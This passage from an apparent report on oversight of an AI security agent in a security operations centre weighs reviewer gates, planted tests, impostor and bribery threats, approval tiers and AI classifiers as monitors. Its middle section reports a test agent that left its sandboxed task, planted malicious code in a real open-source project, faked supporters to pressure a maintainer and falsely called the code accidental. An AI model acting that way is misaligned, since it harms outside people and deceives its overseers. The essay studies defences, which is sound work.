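Telling people to look first may not be enough. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the prompts, but still recalled only 21% of the unmarked cancers. They may have ignored the instruction, or followed it and then changed their minds. A gate that hides the verdict until the reviewer has recorded an answer prevents reviewers from looking at the verdict first, and makes it possible to see whether they changed their answer afterward.

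Under the two-approval rule, however, a reviewer who sees only requests that the agent has approved knows its verdict before opening the case. To hide the verdict, the SOC would have to mix in some alerts that the agent wants to keep open. If these made up half the queue, the reviewer would have twice as many cases to read, so a SOC might do this only for its most serious alerts. The reviewer's decisions on the added alerts would also show how often the agent keeps harmless alerts open.

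### Planted test cases and accountability

Planted requests measure the miss rate, and they may also keep reviewers alert by showing them that the agent can be wrong. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid made more mistakes tended to make fewer errors, though this is only a correlation.

The SOC should also test the agent without the reviewer, by running the same set of attacks against it each month. If the share of attacks that fool the agent rises from 10% to 30%, the organisation will know that it has begun to neglect the agent. A test of the whole system could miss this for a long time if the reviewer was catching most of the extra mistakes. The SOC also needs to add new attacks from time to time, or the engineers may prepare the agent only for the old ones.

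American nuclear sites test their guards with mock attacks. Bunn says these exercises have been very valuable for finding weaknesses, even though the guards know when one is happening. A SOC has an advantage because it can plant a test request without warning the reviewer. Bunn also recommends that people outside the guard force design the exercises that measure the effect of the force's size, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk.

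Tests should also record what the reviewer did, because reviewers can score well while skipping steps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, participants identified or avoided a median of six of eight hazards but completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. About half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% did any of the other steps. In a SOC, the gate could record whether the reviewer opened the travel records before agreeing that a foreign login was legitimate.

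The evidence for personal accountability is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots using automation in simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Putting the reviewer's name on each approval helps with investigating mistakes but probably won't prevent many.

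Giving the reviewer a separate job, such as phoning the employee, may work better than making both checkers responsible for the same one. The gate could require the result of the call instead of the reviewer's agreement with the agent, and keep the alert open until someone has called.

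## Can the attacker manipulate the reviewer directly?

The people in Bono's trial and the Scale X game made mistakes even though nobody was trying to manipulate them personally. An attacker who knows that a human must approve a request can lie to that person, use a compromised agent to argue with them, pester them, or bribe or threaten them. Each approach breaks a different assumption behind the two-approval rule, so a defence against one may do nothing against another.

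| Threat | What the rule assumes | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider deceives the reviewer or takes over the reviewer's account | The facts come from a source the attacker doesn't control, and the approval comes from the reviewer | Confirming through a separately known channel |
| A compromised agent persuades the reviewer | The reviewer judges independently of the agent | Limiting what the agent can say to the reviewer |
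| Repeated requests wear the reviewer down | A refusal settles the matter | Limits on repeated requests, and a right to refuse without penalty |
| Someone bribes or threatens the reviewer | The reviewer wants to stop harmful actions | Hidden identities, random assignment and a second human |

### Impersonating a colleague

In April 2025, criminals used impersonation to break into two British retailers, Co-op and Marks & Spencer. Rob Elsey, Co-op's chief digital information officer, described the attack on Co-op to MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The attackers posed as an employee, answered several security questions correctly and got the employee's account reset. They began misusing the account about an hour later.

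Co-op's software detected the misuse within minutes, and the company stopped the attackers from deploying ransomware, which locks a victim's data until they pay. The attackers still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth, and Co-op needed about two weeks to restore the affected systems. M&S took two days to discover its intrusion and estimated that it would lose £300 million in profit before insurance. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the same Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the impostor had presented a real individual's details and that the attackers' entry also involved a third party.

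Neither company said that the impersonated person approved security actions. But the same method could defeat the two-approval rule without the reviewer making any mistake. If a help desk resets the reviewer's password for an impostor, the impostor can log in and approve requests, and the gate will record the approvals as valid. Even a SOC that trains its ten reviewers carefully depends on everyone who can reset their accounts, and those people may work for another company. The US cybersecurity agency CISA says Scattered Spider targets large companies and their contracted help desks. Press reports linked the group to the retail attacks.

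In May 2025, *Incidents impacting retailers*, by Ellison and Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations to review how help desks check a person's identity before resetting a password, especially for accounts with extra privileges. A reviewer's account deserves the same care even if it can't change any system by itself. The gate could also suspend a reviewer's right to approve for a day after any reset. If intruders moved as fast as Co-op's attackers, who acted within about an hour, a day's delay would give the account's real owner time to notice.

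The BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks* reports that the same centre has also warned about attackers who pose as the help desk itself. A reviewer might therefore get a call from "IT support" about a request awaiting approval.

### Confirming through a separately known channel

Security questions test what a caller knows, and an attacker can find out or buy the answers. The customer records stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in 2025 included addresses, the last digits of social security numbers and transaction histories, the kind of detail a help desk might ask for. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* told customers that attackers seek such information to appear credible.

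Confirming through a separately known channel tests something harder to steal. The reviewer contacts the person using details that the organisation recorded before the request arrived. Suppose that a message from the finance manager explains the 3 a.m. login as approved travel and asks the reviewer to close the alert. The check has four steps:

1. The reviewer ignores any phone number or link in the message.
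2. The gate shows the number that the staff directory held before the alert.
3. The reviewer calls the employee and asks an open question, such as where they were at 3 a.m. Reading out the travel story and asking for a yes would invite a careless yes.
4. The reviewer enters the answer, and the gate keeps the alert open until they have done so.

The last step matters because people skip checks when they are busy. Suppose a false story convinces the reviewer half the time, and the attacker controls the employee's phone in 5% of cases. If the reviewer always calls, the attacker succeeds 2.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.05). If the reviewer skips one call in five, the attacker succeeds 12% of the time, nearly five times as often. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a SOC should make sure the calls happen before it works on making the phone line more secure.

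A phone call can also reach the attacker instead of the employee. The National Law Review, summarising an official advisory on Scattered Spider, describes attackers who persuaded phone companies to move a victim's number to a SIM card the attackers held. An email can also reach the attacker if the employee's account has been hijacked. For the most serious requests, the reviewer could ask someone who knows the employee to speak to them in person or on video.

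### Fake supporters for malicious code

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to pressure a human reviewer during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had set agents a hacking challenge in a simulated network, given them internet access, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. One agent, running Anthropic's model Mythos 5, went outside the challenge and tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Maintainers, who may be volunteers or employees, decide which changes to accept.

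The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. According to The Record, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub publicly identified the malware. The agent then rewrote the code's history, claimed it had included the malicious part by accident, and arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look like independent feedback. The maintainer refused the change.

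Endorsements are useful evidence only if they come from different people. Anyone who controls five accounts can produce five endorsements about as easily as one, so a reviewer should give no weight to praise from accounts whose owners nobody can identify. In a SOC, an attacker could similarly send several messages from "colleagues" confirming that a login was part of a test. One call to the person running the test would be better evidence than all of those messages.

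The maintainer refused in this case, but one refusal is weak evidence of how often reviewers would refuse. A maintainer who approved half of all such requests would still have had a 50% chance of refusing this one. The public warning may also have helped, and a SOC's requests are not public. AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

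The behaviour was also uncommon, even in these permissive conditions. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it from doing so. In its technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, but the maintainer faced the same fake endorsements either way.

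An agent that can create accounts might provide the second approval itself. Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer at the technology company Infineo, raises this problem in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, saying that people in a large organisation may accept an approval with a random name on it. He suggests checking that a person is present, for example with a thumbprint or a physical security key. Accepting approvals only from keys handed to named reviewers in person would stop an agent from inventing a reviewer, but the agent could still deceive a real one.

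### When the agent argues its case

A compromised agent is better placed than an outsider to manipulate the reviewer, because the reviewer already reads its work every day. If the reviewer can chat with the agent, the agent can also answer each doubt as it comes up.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well current models and skilled humans persuade people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

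The human persuaders were experienced and had strong incentives to persuade. The 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

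| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved slightly, but possibly by chance. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans.

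The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants seemed largely unable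 to tell which claims were false.

These results may not carry over to a trained reviewer judging a technical request. The participants were forming opinions about policies, whereas a reviewer can often check a claim against a log. The participants also had no duty to resist and lost nothing by changing their minds. A change in agreement also differs from an approval, since someone who moves from 20 to 33 on a 100-point scale still disagrees. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who would not volunteer for such conversations might respond differently.

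However, knowledge gave participants only limited protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 points among less-informed ones. The persuasion faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but this wouldn't help a SOC, because the reviewer only has to stay convinced until they press "approve".

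### Limiting what the agent can say

Making the AI respond at human length and speed worked better than coaching its human opponents, which suggests that a SOC should restrict the agent before training reviewers to resist arguments. The gate could limit the agent's reason to 50 words and require each factual claim to cite a record that the gate has fetched. It could also remove the chat, so that a reviewer with a question would search the log store or ask a colleague.

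These limits would make the agent less persuasive, but it could still do harm. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, the most persuasive humans in the study. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it's unclear which mattered. A reviewer may not need much persuading, since Bono's analysts missed 46% of malicious emails after seeing only a false verdict and a short explanation.

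Restricting the agent can make it harder for an honest agent to explain a complicated incident. For example, 50 words may not be enough to explain why an unfamiliar program is dangerous. In that case the agent can point to more records, which the reviewer can read without trusting the agent's account of them.

### Wearing the reviewer down

In September 2022, an attacker breached the ride-hailing company Uber after a contractor approved a login that was not their own. According to Uber, the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password and tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which at first kept the attacker out, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

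With a yes-or-no prompt, the attacker can try again each time the user declines, and one mistaken approval lets them in. Software companies responded with number matching, which Microsoft began to enforce for prompts in its Authenticator app in May 2023. The login screen shows a number that the user has to type into the app. Someone who didn't start the login doesn't have the number, so they can't approve it out of irritation or by touching the wrong button. Number matching would probably have stopped the Uber attacker at that point, unless the attacker had also talked the contractor into entering the number.

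A SOC can't copy this method directly. With a login, only the genuine user should see the number. With a security action, the agent starts every request, so a harmful request would come with a number too. The gate could instead require the reviewer to find the affected account's number in the evidence and type it in. This would prevent accidental approvals and make the reviewer look at the target, but it wouldn't show whether the request was legitimate.

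Besides enforcing an approval budget, the gate should record refusals. When the same action is requested again on the same account, the gate should show the reviewer the earlier refusal and require new evidence. Otherwise the attacker can repeat the request until it reaches a reviewer who is in a hurry.

Pressure can also come from people, or from accounts that look like people. For years, one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools used in many versions of Linux. In 2022, several little-known accounts complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and urged him to let someone else help. He gradually gave more authority to a contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had sent useful changes for months. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions containing a hidden way into other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer,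 noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, traced the cause and warned the public in March. Many observers suspect that the complaining accounts were part of the same operation, but nobody has proved it.

The pressure on Collin, the XZ maintainer, led him to share the power to approve changes. Jia Tan could then approve his own work, so he didn't have to get Collin to approve a bad change. A SOC should therefore require two existing reviewers to agree before anyone becomes a reviewer, and no reviewer should be able to approve a request they helped to create. A second trusted person checking each XZ release might have found the hidden code, although the attacker had disguised it well. More help from people Collin already knew would also have made the complaints less effective.

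Garcia argues that overwhelmed reviewers are a bigger threat to ordinary organisations than elaborate manipulation by AI. His company's agents can generate dozens of code changes a day that need human approval, and he worries that people will approve them just to clear the backlog. He bases this on experience and gives no data. His argument is plausible, but an attacker can exploit the same weakness by sending a harmful request on a day when reviewers already have a large backlog.

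### The right to refuse without penalty

Reviewers who refuse a legitimate request hear about it at once, from a colleague who can't log in or a manager who wants the server back, but they may not find out for weeks that they approved a harmful one. This gives them a personal reason to approve doubtful requests even when the organisation would prefer a refusal.

Let *p* be the chance, in the reviewer's own estimate, that a request is harmful. Suppose that wrongly refusing costs the reviewer 1 unit of trouble and wrongly approving costs 10. A reviewer who wants to avoid trouble refuses only if

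10*p* > 1 − *p*

The reviewer therefore approves any action they consider less than about 9% likely to be harmful. If the organisation cuts the trouble from a wrong refusal to a tenth of its original level, the threshold falls to about 1%. The lower threshold is far closer to what the organisation wants for an action that could shut down a hospital's records.

The reviewer's right to refuse has to work in practice. Managers shouldn't rank reviewers by speed or by how many requests they approve, and someone other than the reviewer should deal with complaints about refusals. If a senior person insists on an urgent exception, the reviewer needs permission to treat the urgency itself as suspicious and call that person back on a known number, which delays a genuine request by a few minutes.

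Reviewers could also abuse the right to refuse by rejecting every difficult request. The planted test requests described earlier can reveal this if some of them are legitimate. The organisation can then correct a reviewer's pattern of decisions without punishing any single refusal.

### Bribery and threats

All the defences so far depend on the reviewer trying to make the right decision. A bribed reviewer may understand the request perfectly and approve it anyway.

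In May 2025, Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support agents. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), these agents copied the records of less than 1% of the exchange's monthly traders. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick these customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused, offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction, and promised to repay customers who had been tricked. Weiss and Roberts (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the breach could cost the company as much as $400 million. By December, a former support agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

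The support agents earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the writer Molly White. The criminals demanded $20 million, more than 4,000 times that salary. Low pay doesn't make people dishonest, but it lets an attacker offer a life-changing sum and still expect a large profit. An organisation that pays reviewers poorly to guard valuable systems creates the same imbalance.

Coinbase's support agents needed no approval to open a customer's record because they did so all day, and asking a second person to approve each lookup would have been impractical. Fixed rules could have helped more, such as letting agents open only the records of customers who had contacted them and limiting how many they could open per day. The agents also couldn't access passwords or move customers' money, which limited the direct damage. Coinbase says its own monitoring detected the improper access, and that it had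 already dismissed the people involved when the demand for money arrived.

Under the two-approval rule, a bribed reviewer still can't act without the agent's approval. In the earlier example, where the agent is fooled 30% of the time and an honest reviewer 10%, a bribe raises the attacker's chance per try from 3% to 30%. Each success costs the attacker about 1,333 units with an honest reviewer and about 33 after a bribe. Because the bribe works more than once, it is worth up to about 1,300 units to an attacker who wants one success and about 13,000 to one who wants ten. If the attacker also controls the agent, the rule offers no protection.

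Threats have the same effect as bribes but need no willing accomplice. The right to refuse without penalty doesn't help a reviewer who is afraid for their family. That reviewer needs a way to alert the organisation without the attacker noticing, and the organisation needs to make it hard for attackers to work out whom to threaten.

### Hidden reviewers, random assignment and a second human

An attacker can bribe or threaten only someone they can identify. The agent that pressured the open-source maintainer first researched who the maintainers were, which was easy because such projects work in public. A SOC can keep its reviewers' names out of everything the agent reads and return only "approved" or "refused" with a request number. The protected log records the reviewer's real name, so investigators can still find out who approved what. Hiding names is less useful in a small team where everyone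 knows who is on duty, or once an intruder can read the staff's messages.

Random assignment protects reviewers whose names do leak. The gate locks the contents of the request, then picks a reviewer from a pool, and neither the agent nor the reviewers can influence the choice. Suppose the attacker has bribed one of ten reviewers and the honest ones make mistakes independently of one another. The table shows the chance that a harmful request gets human approval after the attacker has fooled the agent.

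| Who reviews the request | Honest reviewers miss 10% | Honest reviewers miss 46% |
|---|---|---|
| The bribed reviewer, every time | 100% | 100% |
| One of the ten, chosen at random | 19% | 51% |
| Two of the ten, chosen at random, who must both approve | 2.8% | 26% |

Choosing the reviewer at random removes most of the value of a bribe when honest reviewers are good at catching harmful requests. If they miss nearly half of them, the attacker hardly needs a bribe, and it makes more sense for the defender to start by improving the evidence reviewers see and hiding the agent's verdict from them.

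Random assignment also fails if the attacker can keep resubmitting a request. If one reviewer in ten is bribed, a request sent ten times has a 65% chance of reaching that person at least once. Recording refusals fixes this, because the next reviewer can see that the first one said no. Random assignment also doesn't work when only one reviewer is on duty, as may happen at 3 a.m. An organisation with offices in several time zones can share a pool of reviewers among them, but a smaller one may have to wake somebody up.

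A second human is the strongest protection against bribery and threats, because the attacker must then corrupt or deceive two people they did not choose. It is also expensive, so it suits only the most serious actions. The two people should work in different teams and answer to different managers, so that one superior can't pressure both. Neither should see the other's decision before making their own, or the second check may be primed by the first, as nurses' checks usually were in Westbrook and colleagues' study. At least one of them should also make the phone call, so that they don't both depend on the same forged record.

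## Which actions are worth a human approval?

A second approval takes up reviewers' time, slows the response to an attack and blocks some legitimate work. Suppose an AI security agent makes 600 requests a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours a day, or two and a half eight-hour shifts.

Requests also cluster during an attack, when delay does the most damage. If 60 arrive within ten minutes, a single reviewer needs two hours to clear them, and the last one waits almost that long. An attacker can create such a queue by setting off harmless alerts.

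False refusals add up too. If the agent wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests, the reviewer wrongly refuses 2%, and their mistakes are independent, 6.9% of legitimate requests will be refused (1 − 0.95 × 0.98). That figure could be as low as 5% if the reviewer's mistakes all fall on requests that the agent would refuse anyway. At 6.9%, a task that needs five requests approved has a 30% chance of at least one false refusal.

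Strict automated gates have the same problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that select which permissions an agent needs for a task. A fine-tuned version of the language model RoBERTa-large removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, did so in 11% but left more unnecessary permissions in place.

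### Requiring every approval or accepting any one

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how organisations combine the judgements of people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In the 1985 working paper behind the article, they compare a hierarchy, where two bureaus must both approve a project, with a polyarchy, where either of two firms can adopt it alone.

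If each checker approves a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the probability that the checkers disagree. The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects and fewer good ones, and the choice between the two arrangements depends on whether a project should be accepted when the checkers disagree.

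The table applies this to two independent checkers who each approve 95% of legitimate requests and 20% of malicious ones.

| Rule | Legitimate requests that go ahead | Malicious requests that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 90.25% | 4% |
| Either can approve | 99.75% | 36% |
| Difference (split verdicts) | 9.5% | 32% |

If one request in 1,000 is malicious, about 300 legitimate requests get a split verdict for every malicious one that does. Refusing them all makes sense only if a malicious action does more than about 300 times as much harm as a false refusal. Wiping a server probably meets that test, while blocking one website for one employee probably doesn't.

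Sah and Stiglitz also let the checkers choose how strict to be. Each checker in a hierarchy knows that the other also checks the project, so its best standard is looser than the one firms choose in a polyarchy. Some of the lost care described in the previous section could therefore be a sensible response to having a second check. It becomes dangerous when the agent's engineers and the reviewer each overestimate how much the other will catch.

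### A rule for deciding

Extra checking also has a cost of its own, which Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weigh against its benefits. A SOC can make the same comparison for each kind of request. Human review is worthwhile if

chance of malice × loss × reviewer's catch rate > cost of review and delay

The left side is the average loss a review prevents. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious and the reviewer catches 70% of the malicious ones. Each review is then worth up to $140 if a malicious action would cost $2 million, or up to 35 cents if it would cost $5,000.

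A two-minute check costs $2 if the reviewer costs $60 an hour. With no other costs, review pays for itself once the possible loss exceeds about $29,000. If the reviewer also wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate requests, and each mistake costs $50 to sort out, that adds about $1 per request and raises the break-even loss to about $43,000.

The chance of malice and the catch rate must both apply to requests the agent has already approved, because the reviewer sees no others. Bono's analysts caught only 54% of the malicious emails the agent had wrongly called harmless. At that catch rate, reviewing the $2 million action is worth $108.

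The chance of malice is the hardest number to estimate, but a rough figure is often enough. If the true chance for the $2 million action is ten times lower than the estimate, a review is still worth $14, far more than the $2 it costs.

Attackers can also cause a large loss through many small actions. If the SOC stops reviewing actions that could each cost $5,000, an attacker who controls the agent can do $2 million of damage with 400 of them. Fixed code should therefore add up the possible losses from unreviewed actions and require approval once the total passes a limit.

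### Containment, permanent changes and closed alerts

The next table applies the rule to four kinds of request, again with a 70% catch rate. The chances and costs are invented, so a SOC would need to replace them with its own.

| Request | Chance of malice | Loss if malicious | Value of review | Cost of review and delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $0.35 | $50 | Act first |
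| Wipe a server and its backups | 1 in 10,000 | $2 million | $140 | $10 | Review |
| Close a serious alert | 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | $350 | $10 | Review |
| Close a minor alert | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $0.35 | $2 | Random audit |

The main drawback of requiring human approval for reversible containment, such as isolating a laptop, is delay, and someone can reconnect the laptop if the agent was wrong. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the company Dariel, told IT-Online that an agent can isolate a single machine with little or no approval. He suggests that an organisation's leaders decide for which processes this is acceptable, knowing that staff may have to reverse 1 or 2% of the agent's actions by hand.

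Isolating 500 laptops at once would shut down the business, even though someone could reverse each isolation. The gate could let the agent isolate five machines an hour and require approval for any more.

Permanent changes are the clearest case for review, because the possible loss is large and an hour's wait usually does little harm. A SOC can sometimes avoid the review by making the change reversible. If the gate keeps a copy of a deleted server for 30 days, a malicious deletion might cost $20,000 instead of $2 million. The value of reviewing a deletion request would then fall from $140 to $1.40, less than the cost of a two-minute check.

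Closing an alert is only partly reversible. Anyone can reopen it, but that doesn't undo what an intruder did in the meantime, so the loss in the formula should include everything that could happen while the alert is closed. For a serious alert, that loss easily justifies a ten-minute check and a phone call.

### Random audits

A SOC that can't review every minor alert can audit a random sample after the agent has closed them. If the agent closes 600 alerts a day, auditing 5% of them takes one hour instead of the 20 needed to review them all.

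If the reviewer catches 70% of the wrongly closed alerts in the audit, each wrongly closed alert has a 3.5% chance of being discovered. This gives almost no protection against an attacker who needs only one alert closed. An attacker who needs 20 closed has a 51% chance of being caught at least once, and one who needs 50 has an 83% chance. Audits therefore work best against a compromised agent that keeps closing alerts for the same attacker.

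The gate should choose which alerts to audit only after the agent has closed them, so the agent can't behave well just for the audited cases. It also has to keep the original evidence. The SOC can audit riskier types of alert more often, but it should audit some of every type so that attackers can't find one that nobody checks. The sample should also include events for which the agent raised no alert.

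Audits also help test the estimated chance of malice, but slowly. After 100 days, reviewers would have audited 3,000 alerts. If they found nothing wrong, the SOC could be 95% confident that the agent wrongly closes fewer than about one alert in 700. At that rate, reviewing a minor alert would be worth up to $5, more than the $2 it costs. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take nearly four years at the same pace, so the decision not to review minor alerts depends partly on a guess.

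### Published guidance on tiers

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends three tiers of human oversight in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions without asking, and medium-risk actions while notifying a human operator. High-risk or irreversible actions need a human's explicit approval. Software outside the agent enforces the tiers, and an automated filter removes requests that break the organisation's policies before a reviewer sees them.

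AWS also recommends a time limit on each request. If no one responds in time, the request goes to another reviewer or the system applies a safe default. Refusing is a safe default when the request is to delete a server, but not when it is to disable a hijacked account.

AWS wants each request to include the agent's reasoning so that the reviewer can decide quickly. To limit automation bias, a SOC should instead hide the reasoning until the reviewer has recorded their own view.

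Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse and three other AWS specialists, and by Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend sending every high-impact action to a human, however confident the system is. They would let low-impact actions run unattended when the system's confidence is high.

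Requiring human approval for high-impact actions, regardless of the agent's confidence, is sensible when someone may be attacking the agent. An attacker might plant a note saying that a login was part of an approved test, to make the agent more confident. If high confidence let the agent skip the review, the note would both mislead the agent and remove the human check.

Rittenhouse and Johnson think the most important safeguard is to block every tool use that a written rule doesn't allow. They also want software to suspend any agent that crosses a set threshold. Stopping the agent needs no human approval, but in a SOC it also stops the agent's defensive work, so someone has to take over its alerts.

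### Are humans indispensable?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026) makes the strongest case for keeping people involved. Of the 21 agent products it examines, 15 ask users to approve individual actions while the agent is running. None relies on a model alone to decide whether an action matches what the user wants.

They give five reasons why people are indispensable:

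- Users' instructions are too vague for a model to check an action against.
- Some decisions depend on information that nobody gave the model.
- An attacker can manipulate a model that checks the agent, just as they can manipulate the agent.
- A person who states a rule or approves an action expresses their wishes directly, so no model has to guess them.
- Companies that build agents have independently chosen to keep people involved.

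Wang, Li and Tian argue that better models won't solve the problems of missing information and manipulation. For a SOC, the argument about missing information is more convincing. If an employee arranged a trip by phone and nobody recorded it, no model can find the trip in the records, but a reviewer can call the employee. This shows that someone has to make the call, but not that the same person has to approve the request.

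The evidence from industry is weaker. A product can ask for approval without its users reading the request, and Wang, Li and Tian themselves describe users as "OK-button machines". Their survey has also become dated quickly. It covers products as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November, most interactive sessions started in a mode where a second model makes the approval decisions.

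Other specialists want fixed limits and fewer prompts. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports this view from the Black Hat security conference and predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. Slankamenac complained to IT-Online that a company can automate a whole investigation and still have to wait for one person to approve the response. He would rather have people set the policy and approve only the most important decisions. He also says that an agent that should never delete a server shouldn't have permission to do so.

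Wang, Li and Tian reply that badly designed approval can be improved. Most people once ignored browsers' warnings about unsafe websites. More people heeded them after researchers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic. Wang, Li and Tian suggest asking for approval only when an agent's action is risky. They cite RTBAS, a system that did this in controlled experiments. It stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%.

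Both camps would drop most prompts and keep human approval for the most consequential actions, so they are closer than they sound. They differ more over decisions that can't be made with fixed limits, such as whether an alert describes a real attack. If no human makes that decision, a SOC has to rely on the agent alone or add a second AI.

### Could a second AI replace the reviewer?

A second AI can review actions quickly, at low cost and without fatigue. Claude Code's automatic mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action that could do real damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of ordinary permission prompts. Most of the actions are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before starting work, so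 they seem to examine some decisions more closely.

To compare users with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked these commands 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

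Anthropic's figures also show how often the human and the AI failed together, which few studies measure.

| | Tester approved | Tester blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 |
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 |

The classifier alone allowed 116 dangerous commands, and requiring both approvals would still have allowed 110. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. At a 5% catch rate, reviewing the $2 million action is worth about $10, which is more than two minutes of a reviewer's time costs but far less than $140.

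These testers were a poor substitute for SOC reviewers because they were busy with another task, saw many prompts, and had no code of their own at stake. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. The result is strong evidence against relying on people to approve a constant stream of commands, but we can infer much less from it about a trained reviewer who examines a few serious requests with the evidence attached.

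The classifier did less well on real mistakes by the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 cases in which the agent had gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the classifier is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and the company still recommended human review of changes to those systems when it made automatic mode the default.

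### Models that make the same mistakes

A second AI adds less protection if it tends to be wrong about the same cases as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on existing sets of test answers and a CV-rating task. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable.

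For yes-or-no approvals, the more useful measure is how often two models are wrong about the same case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model had to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs and was right 91 to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

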